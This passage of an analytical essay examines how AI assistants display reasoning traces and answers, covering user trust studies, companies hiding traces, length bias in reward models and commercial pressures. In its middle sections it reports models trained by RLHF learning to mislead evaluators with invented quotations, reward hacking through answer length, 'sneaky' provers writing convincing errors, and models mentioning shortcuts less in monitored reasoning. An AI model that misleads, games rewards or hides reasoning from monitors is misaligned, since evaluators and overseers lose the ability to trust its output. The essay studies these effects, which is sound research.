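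Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But the last column shows that this share was highest when participants saw only the answer. In a footnote, they attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer shown on its own, but that is also a reason a trace might help.

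People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments. But these arguments raised acceptance of right answers less than the trace did, and that difference matters more as the assistant improves. If people responded in the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 72 of 100 answers correctly with the trace, 66 with two-sided arguments and 59 with the answer alone.

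All of these differences are uncertain. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so the difference between two conditions has a standard error of roughly 7 points. For wrong answers, the change from bare answer to trace was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −14 to +14, which is consistent with either a large harmful effect or a large helpful one. The gain of 14.6 points on right answers has an interval from about 2 to 28. The interval for the gain in discrimination is −4 to 34, so there may be no gain. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7.3 points with two-sided arguments, with an interval for the change from −21 to +7. The true intervals are wider, because these were calculated as if each judgement came from a different person, when each person made eight.

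A study of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. To detect a 5-point change in the acceptance of wrong answers, the researchers would have needed nearly 400 people in each condition. The experiment therefore can't show whether traces mislead people or inform them, but it gives a reason to doubt that traces are harmful enough to justify hiding them on that ground alone.

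One pattern in the results suggests that people judge traces by the wrong signals. Participants said that 56.5% of traces had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. The published percentages imply that about 45% of the answers with a "helpful" trace were wrong, compared with about 56% of the others. Acceptance therefore differed by 51 percentage points between the two groups, while the error rate differed by about 11.

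### Missed errors and unused knowledge

Readers can use a trace to guard against an error only if they notice the error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one scene, made up of an image and a short text. With it came a model's verdict on whether the behaviour in the scene was morally acceptable, and a chain of reasoning. Some chains had no planted errors, but in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

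| Chain of reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who noticed an error in a flawed chain of reasoning gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean chains. Trust also correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82), and people who agreed were less likely to report a flaw. Park and colleagues call agreement the dominant influence on trust, but the correlation doesn't establish which came first. Someone might agree because the reasoning seemed sound, or think it sound because they agreed. On moral questions, where there is no answer key, agreeing with a judgement is also a sensible reason to trust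 whoever made it.

Adding phrases such as "without doubt" also had an effect, reducing the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%, while trust ratings stayed the same.

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice. A missing step raised the share of people who reported an error by only 24 points, from 15.5% for clean chains. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unedited chains that the researchers collected from six models. This is a problem for summaries, because they leave steps out by design. A reader who notices a gap in a summary can't tell whether the model skipped the step or the summariser removed it.

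Seeing an AI's reasoning can also make people rely less on what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people predict whether job candidates would be hired, with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People decided once on their own and again after seeing the advice. In the first 20 cases, they and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, people also saw a rating for personality fit, the most important of the three, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

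One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while the others saw a brief or long tidied version of its reasoning. When people had the extra rating, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without its reasoning, 81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the long one. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points in the group without reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the long one. Part of that gap may be because the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 cases, leaving less room to improve. Still, people used their own information less when they could see a fluent account that left it out. Cutting the reasoning to a third of its length made no detectable difference, so a short summary may not avoid the problem.

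Other models may be influenced in the same way. Exame describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's published account doesn't explain why it missed more with the trace or give the number of records. In other experiments, however, traces helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

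People find errors in reasoning traces when the traces are short and they know to look. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in GPT-5's reasoning, laid it out in six formats and asked 50 participants to find the errors. With plain step-by-step text, participants located the error 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct traces. With a format that set out a plan and then carried it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, yet more participants named this format as their favourite than any other. Each percentage seems to rest on only about two dozen responses, and the traces averaged fewer than four steps.

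### What each company shows, and the case about copying

OpenAI set the pattern of showing users a summary of the model's reasoning in September 2024 with o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It gave three reasons for withholding the full trace: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the trace for signs of misbehaviour. After DeepSeek released R1, which showed users its traces, OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said that showing everything would help competitors copy OpenAI's models but that power users wanted to see more. The company soon made its summaries more detailed.

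Google at first let developers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's full reasoning in its testing tool. It switched to summaries in May 2025, saying that an organised format with headings would be easier to understand and debug.

Anthropic also moved towards showing less of the reasoning. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it showed the full trace, arguing that this would help people check answers and let researchers compare the model's private reasoning with its answers to users. It also warned that the trace might not reflect how the model actually reached its answer, and that attackers could learn from it. From Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic used a smaller model to summarise the longest traces, and developers who needed the originals could ask for access. It now returns only summaries, which it says in its documentation prevent misuse.

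Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't hide the trace from whoever runs the model. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows others to train models on its output. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it gave developers the full trace but told them not to show it to end users, because it might contain invented or harmful content.

The copying that OpenAI worries about is called distillation. A developer collects questions, traces and answers from a strong model and trains a weaker one to reproduce them. The answer to a hard maths problem may be a single number, which teaches the weaker model very little, while a trace gives it hundreds of worked steps to imitate. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples generated with R1 to train smaller models that others had published. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues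 used only 1,000 questions with traces from a Google model. Training an open model on these for 26 minutes on 16 processors raised its score on a set of competition problems from 27% to 50%.

Copying is a real threat and a candid reason for hiding the trace, but it concerns the company's position, not the user's. Hiding the trace also leaves other ways to copy a model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's output. It said that some of the prompts had asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. A company can reply that such text is more expensive to collect and easier to block. Hiding the trace would then slow copying, which may be enough for a firm only months ahead of its rivals.

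### Readability and the developers' complaint

Readability is a strong reason to give ordinary users summaries of a model's reasoning. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small DeepSeek model that wrote more than 15,000 tokens on average for each maths question. That is roughly 11,000 words, which would take about 45 minutes to read to check one answer. *RETRACE* presents two interactive displays that divide a reasoning trace into labelled phases, each with a summary that opens to show the original text. In a test with 18 people, the displays took less effort than the raw text and made it easier to describe the model's strategy.

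Developers have objected most to losing access to the model's original reasoning. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained on the day of OpenAI's first release that hiding how a model handled a complex prompt was a big step backwards for people who build on it. Google's change drew similar protests on its developer forum. Someone whose program fails one time in fifty wants to know whether the model misread an instruction, ignored a document or made an arithmetic error. A summary such as "Reviewed the instructions and calculated the total" could describe any of these failures. Google acknowledged that some uses needed the full text, but kept the summaries.

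The complaint has limits, because an unfaithful trace can send a developer after the wrong cause, as the experiments with hints suggest. But developers, unlike most users, can change the instruction, run the program a hundred times and see whether the failures stop. A trace is therefore useful to them as a source of guesses even when it isn't a reliable record. Readability justifies choosing what to display first, but not refusing the full text to someone who asks for it, so a company that refuses must be relying on one of its other reasons.

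### Keeping the reasoning free of pressure to look good

OpenAI's third reason is that a trace is useful for monitoring only if the model has no incentive to clean it up. If users could see the trace, the company would be tempted to train the model to keep it polite, on-message and free of alarming remarks. The model might then learn to leave out the remarks while behaving as before. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that, at Google, penalising shortcuts in a model's written reasoning made the model mention them less.

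One objection is that this is a reason to avoid training on traces but not a reason to hide them. A company could publish the raw text and never reward or penalise it. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showing the model's trace but training only its answers for tone and character.

In practice, it is hard to show users a model's reasoning trace without also training the model to make it presentable. People rate an answer partly by the trace above it, so training on those ratings also shapes the trace to some degree. Embarrassing screenshots would give companies another reason to tidy it. In a mild example, DeepSeek found that an early version of R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, so it added a reward for sticking to one. The company reported that this made the text more readable and the model slightly less capable. If users see a summary by a second model instead, a company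 can make the summary presentable and leave the trace alone.

That arrangement protects the trace as evidence, but only for people allowed to see it, and outside researchers have to ask for access. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily required the UK AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI's own models to process full traces, presumably to keep the traces out of competitors' systems. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. Ordinary users can't check whether the summary they see matches the trace it came from.

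## How training, published rules and settings decide what is shown

People who rate a model's answers influence its reasoning trace even when the company doesn't intend to shape the trace. They affect the answer much more directly, including its length, how sure it sounds and how much explanation comes with it. Companies also publish rules for their models' behaviour, and developers and users can ask for shorter or longer answers.

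### How a preference for length gets into a model

Most assistants go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score R that predicts these choices, usually with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

This score then serves as the reward when the developer trains the assistant by reinforcement learning.

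Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The reward model can fit this by scoring the longer answer 0.2 higher. Raters would still choose the shorter answer 45% of the time, but training always favours the higher score, so their slight preference consistently pushes the assistant towards longer answers.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small Llama model with RLHF on questions that call for long answers, and its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared only answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward remained for these questions, 27% for a set of dialogues and 53% for technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the original 56%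 of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the reward model.

Much of what the reward model had learned was to score longer answers higher. The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the model's scores on the first set of questions had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the data by length, the model's accuracy in predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

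### Correcting for length

Automatic tests had the same bias. AlpacaEval, a popular one, has a language model compare an assistant's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model won 64.3% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

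Their correction estimates how often the assistant would win if both answers were the same length. It fits the judge's choices to a formula with three terms:

P(win) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + difficulty of the prompt)

The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. Setting the length difference to zero gives the corrected score. With this correction, the same instructions moved GPT-4 Turbo's score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking of models also matched human votes on the website Chatbot Arena more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, but it means that padding does little to raise a model's rank.

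Developers have since tried to remove the bias from reward models too, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five open reward models a wrong answer to a maths problem and a right answer that was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones penalised them so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

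All five reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. When both answers were wrong, they scored the direct one higher than the one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the right answer began that way, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. This may harm users more than padding does, because an assistant trained on such scores learns to leave out expressions of doubt, one of the few signals that could help a reader decide which answers to check. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding and removing the direction in the reward model's internal activity that distinguishes hedged answers from direct ones. The reward models then scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong and direct answers higher on those they got right.

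Commercial developers don't publish their reward models, so the evidence about their products comes from the answers those products give. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a few words or one line of code. They counted the characters beyond a minimal answer, such as "Jupiter" for the largest planet. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest overall score, about 23 extra characters, while GPT-5.2 had 87. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date (0.21 across 57 models) is weak and could be due to chance. GPT-5 added a median of only 8.5 characters when answering simple factual questions, so a capable model can give a nearly bare answer if its developer trains it to.

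The problem persists. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of ways models raise their scores without doing the task better, ranks using style, especially length, as the most common. It also cites a strong bias toward length in reward models that score individual reasoning steps, which could lengthen reasoning traces as well as answers.

### When training for approval makes errors convincing

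Raters can also reward an argument for sounding right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects wrong answers. They trained small open models on two tasks. One was writing programs, and the other was choosing between two answers to a question about a long passage and arguing for the choice.

For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model based on the judgements of careful evaluators and another based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people checking programs in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. Two groups then judged outputs from before and after training. The 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question, and the 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes per program.

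| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful evaluators | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own correctness hardly changed. If it is treated as constant, the table can be used to calculate how many of the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. An extra approval of a wrong output adds a mistake and one of a right output removes a mistake, so the extra approvals of wrong outputs equal half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in mistakes. For programming, this is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14.3 points, which is the entire increase in approval. For the reading model trained on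 Chatbot Arena votes, it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the other reward model, people approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and their judgments became less accurate than coin tosses.

Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. Contradictions of this kind gave Theta's users a weak warning, but RLHF seems to have removed them. After RLHF, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One argument included made-up quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

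When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem was what the training rewarded. The size of the effect is harder to apply to current products, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than anyone can read carefully in three minutes, and readers had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also small, and the programming reward was weak by design.

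More recent evidence on approval is indirect. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) compared models' scores on a test of false statements with their ratings on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Higher-rated models were generally more factual, which counts against the idea that popular models are merely persuasive. But ratings were almost unrelated to whether a model challenged a false assumption in the user's question. Berenstein suggests that people prefer models that don't contradict them.

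### Training for correctness, and training to be checked

Rewarding correctness alone has a different drawback, as it can make a model's solutions harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding it only for the right final answer. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

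The researchers, then at OpenAI, tried to prevent this with a game between two models. The *prover* writes solutions, and the *verifier*, a much smaller model, scores how convincing they are. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, so that it scores right ones higher.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role its task is to be right and convincing, and in the "sneaky" role to be wrong and convincing.
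3. The researchers reward the prover according to the verifier's score and whether the solution suits the role. They then add its new solutions to the mixture and train a fresh verifier for the next round.

Let v be the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for that problem and role. The reward is then

- +v, if v is positive and the solution suits the role
- −v, if v is positive and the solution does not suit the role
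- −1, if v is zero or negative.

Under the last rule, a helpful prover loses a point for a correct solution that the verifier rates as less convincing than average. This pushes it to write solutions that a weaker reader can follow. The sneaky role keeps the verifier from accepting solutions for their style alone, because each new verifier has to learn to reject the kinds of misleading solutions that earlier ones accepted.

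Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people checked them faster and more reliably. By the end they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and far more often right. The original model had learned from solutions written by people. The helpful solutions were still less accurate than those from the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but not when it had a ten-thousandth or was as large as the prover.

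This is the closest thing to a training method for the checkable explanations that Fok and Weld call for. But it needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it only on school maths. Its by-product is a model that is good at writing subtle errors.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest the tax may be avoidable. One model could reason in whatever way makes it most accurate, and a second could turn that reasoning into a justification people can check. Products that hide the trace and show a summary divide the work similarly, but a company could train the summariser to write summaries that people can check or ones that merely please them. If the company trained it on raters' approval, the results of Wen and colleagues would apply to the summary.

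### What brevity does to accuracy

Asking for a short answer, to counter padding that may come from training, can make the answer worse. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 876 questions drawn from satirical articles and posts in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. No country did, and a good answer would say so or admit to knowing of no such plan. About half the questions came with a neutral instruction or none, and the rest with an instruction to answer briefly.

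Models accepted the false premise more often when told to be brief. The difference was statistically significant for 11 of the 17, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The largest difference was 20%, with over 400 questions in each group. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, showed no clear effect.

In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, written for Giskard, the AI-testing company behind Phare, Dora (2025) explains that a rebuttal takes more space than an answer. Length can't be the only reason, since "No country has such a plan" is short enough for any of the instructions. The instruction may also hint that the question has a brief factual answer, such as a country's name. A model that doesn't reason beforehand has to do its reasoning in the answer. If its first word is "Italy", it has accepted the premise before writing anything that might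 have shown it to be false.

Longer answers aren't generally more accurate. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which wordy answers were often less accurate than concise ones, partly because models write more when they are uncertain. They also cite a test in which models introduced errors by doing calculations the questions didn't need. The Phare result is therefore best read as a warning about questions with a false premise. Instructions to be brief also affect models differently. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), they shortened large models' answers by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but small models' answers by only 15%.

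A model that reasons in a hidden trace before answering can notice a false premise there and then reply in one line. The length of the visible answer then need not affect its accuracy, and no longer shows how much work went into it. In Borisov and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 wrote almost the same amount of extra visible text with reasoning switched on (90 characters) as without it (87).

One reason for caution is that an instruction to be brief may shorten the hidden reasoning as well as the answer. *SEER* (2025) reports that asking for concise reasoning on programming tasks shortened the reasoning traces of most models tested. Accuracy held steady or improved in several cases, but that may not hold for false premises, which differ from programming errors. Another reason is that reasoning models may not use their hidden reasoning to check a question's assumptions. Berenstein found them better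 than other models at rejecting false claims that users asked about directly, but no better when the question assumed the falsehood. Berenstein's results do not repeat the brevity comparison, so they do not show whether reasoning models lose accuracy when told to be short.

Even if hidden reasoning keeps a short answer as accurate as a long one, the short answer gives the user less to check. A developer who measured only accuracy would see no harm in cutting the explanation.

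### The companies' published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the defaults in the first version, from 2024, including "Express uncertainty" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". That version also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

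Fein and colleagues use nearly the same order as their standard for an unbiased reward model, but all five reward models they tested reversed the last two places. A company can therefore publish a sensible rule about uncertainty while training on scores that work against it.

In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI said the assistant should mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. The assistant should normally express that uncertainty in words and give a percentage only on request. For response length, OpenAI weighed thoroughness against the time and money that redundant text wastes, and let users and developers override the default.

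Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives less direction about length, though it counts needless caveats as a fault. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning, and wants the reasoning before an answer to reflect what really drives Claude's behaviour. It also goes further than OpenAI on the user's own judgement. It accepts that people will rely on AI for things they can't check, as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, but wants their trust to depend on whether the AI deserves it, which is close to Lee and See's idea of appropriate trust.

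In these versions, neither company required a source for every factual claim. Both let the model judge when a user needs evidence, so training strongly affects what users get. Models also don't always do what the rules aim for. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100.

### Settings for length

OpenAI introduced a "verbosity" setting for developers with GPT-5 in August 2025. It can be set to low, medium or high and controls how much the model writes in its answer. A separate setting controls how much the model reasons first, so a developer can ask for long reasoning and a short reply. Anthropic introduced an "effort" setting with Claude Opus 4.5 that November. It affects everything the model writes, including its reasoning, so a developer who lowers it to get shorter answers may also get less reasoning. In the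 consumer apps, ChatGPT has offered an "Efficient" style, and Claude has offered "Concise" and "Explanatory" styles.

These controls set how much text the model writes, but what gets left out depends on the model. A low setting could remove pleasantries, or it could remove a caveat or the one sentence the user could have checked. The same setting also applies to a question about Jupiter and one about a drug dose, unless someone changes it in between.

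Often the developer, rather than the user, chooses how much an assistant shows. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can set the verbosity or ask for brief answers in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the conversation and users normally don't see. A customer who gets a one-line answer then can't tell whether the question was simple or the developer had asked for short answers.

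## Commercial pressures on what an assistant shows

A developer who sets an assistant to give short answers may be trying to save money, since model providers charge by the token. Short answers also take less time to generate. Companies also want to keep users, sell advertising and satisfy customers who demand sources, and these aims can conflict. A company that gains from leaving something out may have done so for another reason, and companies seldom publish the internal records that would show why.

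### What extra words cost

English text averages roughly four tokens for every three words, so a 40-word answer takes about 53 tokens and a 300-word answer about 400. The table applies these token counts to the output prices Anthropic listed in late 2026.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | A million 40-word answers | A million 300-word answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | $27 | $200 |
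| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $533 | $4,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $1,067 | $8,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $2,133 | $16,000 |

On Opus 5.5, the extra 260 words cost about 0.7 cents per answer. The cost could be closer to one cent, because Anthropic warns that the tokenizer it introduced with Opus 4.7 can split the same text into up to 35% more tokens.

Who pays for the extra words depends on the product. A firm that builds on Claude pays by the token, so longer answers cost the firm more and bring Anthropic more revenue. On a free or flat-rate plan, the provider bears the cost. A service that gave a billion free answers a day would spend nearly $7 million daily on the extra words at Opus prices, or about $170,000 at Haiku prices. A provider's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

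Reasoning and searching can cost much more than explaining. If Opus 5.5 writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, that adds 4 cents, five times the price of the whole 300-word answer. Hiding the reasoning doesn't reduce this cost, because the model has still written it. In an older price list, Anthropic charged $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each, plus the price of the tokens the model reads. If a search returned 5,000 tokens of text, reading them would add 2 cents at Opus 5.5's input price, so the search would cost about four times as much as the 260 words of explanation. A company that wanted to cut costs would save more by having its assistant search less often than by cutting explanations, but the assistant would then have fewer pages to cite.

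The delay follows a similar pattern. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. At that speed, the short answer takes one second and the long one nearly eight. But the text appears as the model writes it, at about 40 words per second, far faster than anyone reads. Readers mostly wait for the reasoning that comes first, and 2,000 tokens of it would take 38 seconds. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price, so some customers evidently care about speed.

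OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* provides direct evidence that token costs shape models. The company says it trained the model to complete tasks in fewer tokens, with fewer retries and at a lower cost per task. But this concerns whole tasks, such as writing software, in which the visible explanation may be a small part of the total, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI cut explanations to save money. Borisov and colleagues also found that newer models tend to pad simple answers, which suggests that the cost of a few extra sentences has not been decisive.

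### From search results to a single answer

Length matters much more when an assistant speaks. At 150 words per minute, a 40-word answer lasts 16 seconds and a 300-word answer lasts two minutes. The listener can't skim a spoken answer or click on anything. These limits are enough to explain why a voice assistant gives one short answer, whatever the company's commercial interests.

In 2014, before it had chatbots, Google introduced featured snippets, boxes above the search results that quote a passage from one web page and link to it. Its Google Home speaker, launched in 2016, read some of these passages aloud and named the website. In 2017, when people asked whether Barack Obama was planning a coup, the speaker read out a conspiracy site's claim that he might be. Someone who saw the same snippet on a screen could have looked at the other results. Naming the site helped only those listeners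 who knew it was unreliable.

AI Overviews, which Google launched in the United States in 2024, replace the quoted passage with a summary that a model writes from several pages. AI Mode, which followed in 2025, answers like a chatbot. On a phone, a summary of a few paragraphs can push the ordinary links off the screen.

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) measured the spread of AI answers in search by running the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and again in 2025, covering 243 countries. AI Overviews appeared in seven countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries with an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. Across all the countries with AI answers in 2025, these answers appeared for 60% of questions but only 12% of navigational searches, in which people are looking for a particular site.

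The queries stayed the same, so the increase must come from changes at Google. But the percentages don't measure how often people see AI answers in daily life, because the queries came from nine existing collections, including one made up of questions. In Pew's records of Americans' actual searches, AI answers appeared in only about 18%. Many ordinary searches are just attempts to reach a familiar website.

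The spread has continued. On 22 July 2026, Google launched AI answers in France, one of the few countries without them in the 2025 data. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, from June 2026, reports more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than one billion for AI Mode.

Aral and colleagues found references in 92% of AI answers to queries that weren't about Covid, but in 50% of answers to queries about Covid, which readers might have particular reason to check. AI answers also varied less than ordinary search results, linked to fewer little-visited sites and used more sources with low credibility ratings. Users can therefore still leave the page to check an answer, but they have a narrower range of sites to choose from.

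The same study shows how hard it is to establish why a company changed its product. The share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. Aral and colleagues link this rise to an order President Trump signed in January 2025, which ended government efforts to limit misinformation online. They write that the change came almost overnight, but they ran only one round of queries in each year, so they can't tell when between the two rounds it happened. Google may also have decided that its model had become good enough for medical questions, or wanted to keep up with ChatGPT.

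### Keeping people on the page

Google earns most of its search revenue from ads, and advertisers usually pay when someone clicks through to their site. When someone leaves through an unpaid link, Google loses a chance to show them another ad. This gives it a reason to answer questions on its own page, particularly when someone is thinking of buying something. Google has shown ads in some AI Overviews since October 2024.

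There is evidence that Google has steered users towards its own services in ordinary search. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that Google ranked the shopping, flight, train and hotel services of its parent company, Alphabet, more favourably than EU law allows. The decision is about ranking, though, and does not show that Google wrote AI answers to keep people from leaving.

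Click data don't show whether a search that ended without a click saved the user time or left them with an error. Aral and colleagues cite an analysis in which the median share of searches ending without a click was 80% with an AI Overview and 60% without. But the two sets contained different searches, and AI Overviews appear more often for questions that a short text can settle. Aral and colleagues also cite two randomised experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people spent on a task. People were about as accurate as with traditional search when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

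Google said in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it wanted to protect the usefulness of Search for people who want information quickly. That motive is believable, but a wish to keep people on Search would produce much the same page.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI started selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, Geo.tv's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reported that OpenAI had extended the ads to 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Only people on the Free and Go plans see the ads.

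The cost of answers still matters on the free plan, because $1 billion a year in ad revenue is only about one dollar for each of OpenAI's more than a billion weekly users. Adding 260 words to each of ten answers a day would cost about $13 a year per user at OpenAI's list price for its GPT-6 Sol model, which is $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI's own cost is presumably well below that, and it had not yet introduced ads in every market, but the comparison suggests that free users may get shorter answers or cheaper models before paying customers do.

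Advertising can also give a company a reason to keep a conversation going. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how ChatGPT's ad system uses a language model to work out what a person wants over several turns of a conversation. A user who asks which vacuum cleaner to buy, then mentions a dog and a budget, gives the system more information than someone who leaves after the first reply. A link to an independent review might take that user away before an ad appears. OpenAI could therefore earn more from shopping questions if its answers were fuller and contained fewer unpaid links.

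No public evidence shows that OpenAI has changed its answers in this way. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports the company's assurance that ads are clearly labelled, are separate from the model's output and do not influence its answers. This plainly rules out an advertiser paying for a better mention, but it may not rule out general decisions that would help the ad business as a whole, such as how many links an answer contains. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also looking for ways for businesses to interact with users that are, in its words, "more native" to ChatGPT.

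Outsiders could test part of this by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions on plans with and without ads, and counting the words and links in the answers. They would have to make sure both plans used the same model, since free and paid plans often use different models.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads. It argued that advertising would reward companies for holding people's attention, even though the most useful conversation might be short. Anthropic was also trying to win customers from OpenAI, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

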